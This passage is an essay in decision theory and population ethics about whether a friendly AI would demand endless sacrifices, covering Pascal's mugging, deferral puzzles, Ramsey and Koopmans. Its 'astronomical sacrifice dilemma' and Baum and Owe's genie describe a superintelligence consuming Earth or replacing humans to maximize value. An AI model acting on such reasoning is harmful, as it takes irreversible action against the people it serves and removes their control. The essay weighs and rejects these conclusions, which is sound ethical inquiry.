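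Thresholds can also cost people money. Suppose somebody ignores chances below one in a million, and you offer her a cent to promise you $1 million if a certain ticket wins a lottery with two million tickets and exactly one winner. She ignores the risk and takes the cent. If you then make the same offer for every other ticket, she collects $20,000 in total and is certain to owe you $1 million. Petra Kosonen has argued more generally that ignoring small probabilities exposes people to such a series of bets.

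A smoother rule would lower the probability of a promise as its size grows. A commenter on XiXiDu's post proposed at least halving the probability whenever the stakes double. If the probability exactly halves, a mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, but the expected utility of offers of every size together is infinite. Promises of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on each add the same amount, as in the St Petersburg game. To keep the total finite, the probability has to fall faster than the stakes rise. If it falls to a third with each doubling, the total is only three times what the first promise adds.

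XiXiDu also wanted people to put more weight on the consequences of being wrong than on those of being right. This caution may count against preventing extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of one worth −100, full of lasting misery. Survival is worth 80 on average. If bad outcomes count ten times as much as good ones, its value becomes 90 − 100, or −10, and extinction would be preferable. Anyone who wants this caution has to explain why it should apply to the later sacrifice but not to today's donations.

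Researchers still disagree about whether such discounts are necessary, and some proposals depend on the answer. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues for funding research into alternatives to quantum theory. Such a theory might give machines new abilities, and if humans discover the theory first, a more human-friendly form of intelligence might be more likely. The argument depends on several uncertain claims all being true, including that people will find the theory within 50 years and that they could exploit it in practice. According to the paper, the research would deserve support even if the author's credences were a thousand times smaller, unless Pascal's mugging turns out to require a very large discount.

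A better discount might depend on the evidence for an estimate instead of how extraordinary it sounds. Karnofsky's idea of combining an estimate with a prior expectation can work this way. Suppose experience suggests that the effects of projects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If the errors in new estimates are also normally distributed, an estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of e should count as X / (1 + e²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 then counts as about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 counts as only 0.001. But if careful research reduced the error of the second estimate to 1, it would count as 500.

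This discount is based on past experience, and good evidence can overcome it. However, it assumes that extremely large effects are very rare, which believers in astronomical stakes dispute, and we can't learn from the records of ordinary charities how often a project affects the whole future. The method would be easier to apply to the part of a donor's estimate that researchers can test, such as whether a safety technique works on today's AI systems. Nobody has comparable evidence about leaving the universe. Until somebody does, an estimate of how much a share would help the AI escape should be discounted much more heavily.

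## Whether the demand for sacrifice would ever end

XiXiDu's deeper worry was that one sacrifice would lead to another. In *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* he observed that people who work on existential risk seem to disregard many things people usually value, because saving the world outweighs them. He agreed with their assessment but found it troubling. If some later project always has higher stakes, every generation will give up its resources for a better future that none of them will get to enjoy.

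### A reward that is always bigger tomorrow

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a puzzle with this structure, which the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. An immortal owner of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, must decide when to drink it. Whatever day she picks, the next day would have been better. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

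Suppose a community owns 100 units of resources, which double every century until they are used. The community must use them all at once, and each unit is worth 1. Using them now is worth 100, using them in one century is worth 200, and using them in ten centuries is worth 102,400. Each century, the community is right that using them a century later would be better than using them now. But if it postpones every century, it never uses the resources and gets 0.

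*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a crueller version. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. Every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. Trump accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

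Neither case involves risk, as the Lifespan Dilemma does, because the reward is certain if somebody stops. The community's problem depends on endless growth, equally valuable units, a decision that recurs every century, and a goal defined only by the total. Each of the usual solutions changes one of these conditions.

### If growth has to stop

Physics probably sets a limit, since Krauss and Starkman argue that only a finite amount of thinking is possible. If the community knows that it has only ten centuries, it should wait until the tenth, when it will have 51,200 units, and use them all.

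This ends the deferral, but nobody who lives in the first nine centuries gets anything. The wait could be far longer on a cosmic scale, for example if a civilization stored its energy until the universe had cooled.

A finite horizon is also a poor answer to XiXiDu in particular, because the friendly AI he describes would use people's resources to try to survive the end of the universe. If it succeeded, it would remove the limit that was supposed to end the sacrifices.

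### If extra spending matters less and less

Economists met the same problem when they asked how much a country should save. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment because he considered discounting it ethically indefensible. He assumed that a community of constant size lasts forever, that no disaster destroys its savings, and that its enjoyment can reach or approach a maximum rate, which he called Bliss.

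A community that never gets close to Bliss falls short of it by an infinite amount in total, so it has to save. But saving everything would make people miserable on the way. Ramsey's rule balances these concerns by saying that the amount saved each year, multiplied by the value of one more pound spent, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year and Bliss is worth 8 units a year. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss. Saving £1 less out of £300 would delay its progress towards Bliss by 1/300 of a year, losing it 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. Spending that pound would add about as much, so the family should save £300 and spend £200. Ramsey admitted that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest, but the family doesn't save everything, and it can stop saving once it reaches Bliss.

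This conclusion depends in large part on the ceiling on enjoyment. Suppose the community with the doubling stock can now spend part of it each century and let the rest grow. The table shows what share of the 100 units it should spend in the first century, where c is the amount it spends in a century.

| Value of a century's spending | Ten centuries left | A million centuries left | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
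| Linear: c | 0% | 0% | No best plan |
| Logarithmic: ln(c) | 10% | 0.0001% | No best plan |
| Bounded: c / (c + 1) | 30% | 29% | 29% |

A unit saved for a century becomes two, but people will then be spending twice as much, so with logarithmic utility each unit is worth half as much to them. The community should therefore divide its stock evenly among the remaining centuries, before counting growth. With ten centuries left, it spends 10 units in the first, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. With a million centuries left, the first generation gets almost nothing. Diminishing returns solve the problem of endless deferral only if they are stronger than logarithmic.

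With bounded utility, the best plan hardly depends on how long the future lasts. The community spends about 29 units in the first century, 41 in the second and 59 in the third. No generation is deprived, and each lives better than the last.

This result holds for a community of constant size. XiXiDu's friendly AI would escape the universe to support many more beings, so total enjoyment has no limit even if each being's enjoyment does. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Koopmans examined a population that grows forever. He found that a best plan exists if every generation counts equally whatever its size, but not if every person counts equally, because delaying the reward further always increases total utility.

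Shiell (2005) explains why in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. People save partly so that they can later splurge, running down what they have accumulated. If the population doubles every century and investment keeps pace, a splurge that gives each person 1 extra unit is worth 10 billion units when there are 10 billion people, 20 billion a century later, and so on. Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". He concluded that there seems to be no way to give everyone equal weight in a population that never stops growing.

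Counting later people for less would remove the paradox, but this is the discrimination that Ramsey rejected. It can also have abrupt effects. In the original example, where the community uses its stock all at once, suppose it values each century's enjoyment at 60 percent of the previous century's. The 200 units are then worth 120 today, so the community should still wait forever. At 40 percent they are worth 80, so it should use everything immediately.

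Shiell's own solution is to forbid any plan in which consumption per person ever falls. Consumption always falls after a splurge, so the rule excludes splurges and nobody has a reason to save for one. Early generations build up the stock, and later ones must live within the highest level that can last forever. In the doubling example, the community could wait one century and then spend 100 units every century without ever running out. But later generations would have to give up splurges that increase total utility, so a strict total utilitarian would not accept the rule.

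### If the community can bind itself

Suppose again that the community has to use its stock all at once, but can now commit in advance to stop waiting after a certain number of centuries. It will then eventually enjoy the stock. But a thousand centuries is better than a hundred, and a million is better still, so there is no best number to choose.

Arntzenius and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the utility of a longer life levels off, they can advise him to pick a very large number, which brings him close to the maximum utility. If it grows without limit, they can only rank the options, telling him that two years is better than one but not which number to request, since no request is the right one.

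XiXiDu suspected that people have to "draw a lot of arbitrary lines" and refuse to go further. This is generally an unsatisfying answer to an argument, but when there is no best stopping point, an arbitrary line is still better than none.

A community that can't commit itself may do badly even if it reasons well. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with Satan's Apple, which is cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so if she decides about them one at a time, and believes that taking one won't affect what she does later, she has a good reason to take each of them. She then takes them all and has to leave. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly rational and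 suffers only because she can't bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that philosophers should reject this defence of standard decision theory.

Eve's commitment would also have to be almost perfect. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many. The community with the doubling stock is luckier, because a single lapse ends its wait. If it has a 1 percent chance each century of losing patience and spending everything, the chance that it waits longer than a thousand centuries is about 1 in 23,000.

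Separate generations are in a harder position than Eve, since none of them can bind its descendants. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that each piece of the apple has its own adviser, who wants the best for Eve and can't influence the other advisers. They think each adviser should tell her to take the piece. But an adviser who believes the others reason as he does might advise against it, because his doing so is evidence that they will too. This is the familiar dispute over whether to count only the effects of one's own act. A friendly AI could avoid the difficulty if people trusted it to carry out a stopping rule long after they had died.

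### If every generation has a claim

In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, the political theorist Rendall argues that Koopmans's paradox solves itself. If it is right for us to invest nearly all our income, it is right for every later generation in the same position. Everyone would then be poor forever, so no plausible moral theory could require such investment.

This objection is strong against a rule that every generation should give up nearly everything, but weaker against a rule with an end date. If the first nine generations sacrifice everything and the tenth enjoys the result, each can follow the same rule, "save until the tenth century", without perpetual poverty.

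Rendall also questions whether the stock would keep growing at all. He doubts that we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more, though he accepts that people can benefit the distant future by passing on their culture and an unspoiled planet. His doubt is less relevant to energy, provided that an AI can store it for later use.

He concedes that, in theory, the best outcome might involve impoverishing ourselves to give small benefits to people who are already rich. But a theory that required this in practice would have terrible results. He therefore recommends a working rule that every generation should have a decent standard of living.

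Such a rule counts present enjoyment as part of the goal, in a way that later gains can't outweigh. A total utilitarian also counts present enjoyment, but only as one amount in the sum. Suppose each of the first nine generations in the ten-century example gets the 10 units it needs for a decent life. The last generation then has 40,980 units instead of 51,200, about a fifth less.

This also helps with XiXiDu's worry that a single goal would outweigh all the others. A utility function produces a single number, but that number can depend on friendship, knowledge, adventure and many other things. If each has diminishing returns, the best plan provides some of each. He asked whether maximizing expected utility would lead to wireheading, in which people directly stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and do little else. It would if the utility function counted only pleasure, but maximizing expected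 utility doesn't require such a function.

### The astronomical sacrifice dilemma

XiXiDu imagined that people would choose whether to give up their shares, but in the *astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a superintelligence chooses for them. Suppose its builders succeed in giving it the goal they intended, to create as much value as possible with all the energy it can reach. On Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives per second, a delay of less than 10^-19 seconds loses as many lives as there are people on Earth. If using Earth's matter and energy would let the AI start even slightly sooner, it should use them, although this might kill everyone.

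Concern for future generations normally protects people alive today, because future people can't exist without them. An AI that could raise children from stored embryos or create digital minds would no longer need living humans to produce future generations.

The AI might be able to save everybody by copying their minds into a computer. On Bostrom's figures, eight billion minds would need less than a trillionth of one star's output. But copying them and asking for their consent would take time. A one-day delay to the whole project would mean about 10^34 fewer lives, though the AI might avoid this by starting with material from uninhabited planets. The living would then be in danger only if using Earth's resources would speed up the project, but even a tiny speedup would be enough to endanger them, because each instant saved would mean billions more lives.

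One objection is that the same reasoning would apply again. If the AI should sacrifice Earth for a supercluster, it should later sacrifice the supercluster for something larger, and nobody would ever live in any of these futures. Defenders of the dilemma can answer that the reachable universe is finite, so there is a last sacrifice, but this fails if the AI can escape to other universes. They can also answer that long periods may separate the sacrifices, which would give people time to enjoy each stage, though this helps only those who live between two sacrifices.

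### A wish that rearranges the cosmos

The same conflict appears in a thought experiment in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022). Humans find a genie that will grant one wish, and the question is what they should wish for. The genie can do anything the laws of physics allow, such as taking planets apart or sending spacecraft to distant stars, but it can't do its own moral reasoning.

If people wish for as much welfare as possible, the genie may replace them. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce rather than to be happy, so some other arrangement of the same matter would probably be much happier. Baum and Owe ask whether people should accept being replaced by something superior in every morally relevant way, even if all humans would die. They think it is wrong to favour humans merely for being human. But they recognize that many people would consider extinction a terrible loss, and would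 think it unfair to ask anyone to bring about the death of their own family.

They propose preserving Earth and some region around it, and letting the genie make the rest of the accessible cosmos as valuable as possible. Neither side gives up much. Humanity has sent only five probes out of the solar system, so most people's lives could continue much as before. Bostrom has similarly proposed setting aside the whole Milky Way. About 20 billion galaxies are in reach, so the other side would give up roughly one part in 20 billion.

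A strict total utilitarian will still object, because even one star could support far more happy minds than Earth does. Baum and Owe admit that they can't definitively refute this. But they point out that a dispute over the cosmos could cause a war and might even destroy civilization. If sparing the Milky Way lowers the chance of such a war by more than one in 20 billion, a total utilitarian should agree to it too.

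The preserved region is also insurance. If people asked for happiness and got a universe full of smiley faces, with no one there to be happy, Earth would still have some value, as long as the genie respected the boundary.

Baum and Owe also consider whether the genie, or an AI like it, should destroy what it has made and start again if it discovers a better way to create value after transforming the nearest stars. This is XiXiDu's endless sacrifice on a cosmic scale. Baum and Owe suggest treating the first transformed region like Earth, by leaving it alone and using the new method only farther out. Further discoveries would add more rings. This plan answers XiXiDu's worry directly, because nobody who already exists would have to make way for something better, but the inner rings would never benefit fully from what the AI learns later.

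### What different moralities would ask for

A friendly AI acts on human values, so what it would ask of people depends on those values. The table compares three possibilities.

| If human values are | People alive when the AI begins | Their shares of the universe | When the sacrifices end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | The AI replaces them if this increases total well-being | They give up whatever would do more good elsewhere | When no further project would do more good |
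| Person-affecting | The AI protects them | They owe nothing to people who might never exist | When people no longer want to pay for their own benefit |
| Concerned with the total, but with a guaranteed minimum | The AI protects them | They keep the minimum and may owe the rest | At the latest, when only the minimum is left |

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. An AI that held this view would have no reason to kill anyone to make room for happier strangers. But it would also have no reason to fill empty galaxies with new people, and total utilitarians would regard leaving them empty as an enormous waste. The view also doesn't stop someone who might live forever from endlessly putting off enjoyment for her own sake, as the owner of the EverBetter Wine does.

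Total utilitarians can reply that the objection about excessive demands favours whoever happens to be alive when the AI arrives, because it lets one generation keep what could support trillions of others. But many moral theories don't require people to do as much good as possible. On these theories, a person can owe the AI's project a great deal without owing it her life or everything she has.

The limit has to apply to the total, however, not only to each request. Suppose somebody owns 200 billion stars and never has to give up more than half of what she has left. Thirty-eight requests could still leave her with less than one star, so this rule doesn't remove XiXiDu's worry. A rule that always lets her keep one star would remove it, because it would protect her from any number of requests, and it would take almost nothing away from the project.

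### Who decides, and whether the AI is friendly

A friendly AI could help people think, but it couldn't choose a moral theory for them. Its owners would have to decide whose values it should act on and what to do when those values conflict. Baum and Owe doubt that an agreement among the people who control such a technology would be fully fair, because it would affect everyone on Earth and everyone who might exist later, most of whom couldn't take part.

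One suggestion is to divide the cosmos beyond Earth into slices and let different groups use them according to different values. People who wanted to devote everything to escape could then do so with their own slice. The groups would still have to agree on the size of each slice, and a total utilitarian would object to any slice being used badly.

People could also postpone the decision. Baum and Owe mention Ord's "long reflection", in which humanity takes time to consider such questions before it acts. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would waste only one part in a million of their energy, and the expansion of space would put even less out of reach. Even a total utilitarian could accept that loss if reflection made a serious mistake slightly less likely.

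If friendliness means acting on human values, an AI that demanded that people sacrifice everything to maximize total well-being would not be friendly, however much good it did. Most people also care about their families, their own lives and the world they know, and an AI that ignored all of this would be acting on a single moral theory. Some people who lean towards total utilitarianism think "friendly" sets too low a standard, because an AI could be kind to everyone alive and still waste most of the universe. One suggestion was to aim for an "optimal" AI instead.

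The answer would be different if people came to want the sacrifice after thinking carefully and without pressure. An AI that then accepted their resources would be acting on their values, though XiXiDu might still ask who was left to enjoy life. Humanity in general would have to want it. If only the AI's builders did, a friendly AI would refuse, even though an obedient one would carry out their wish.
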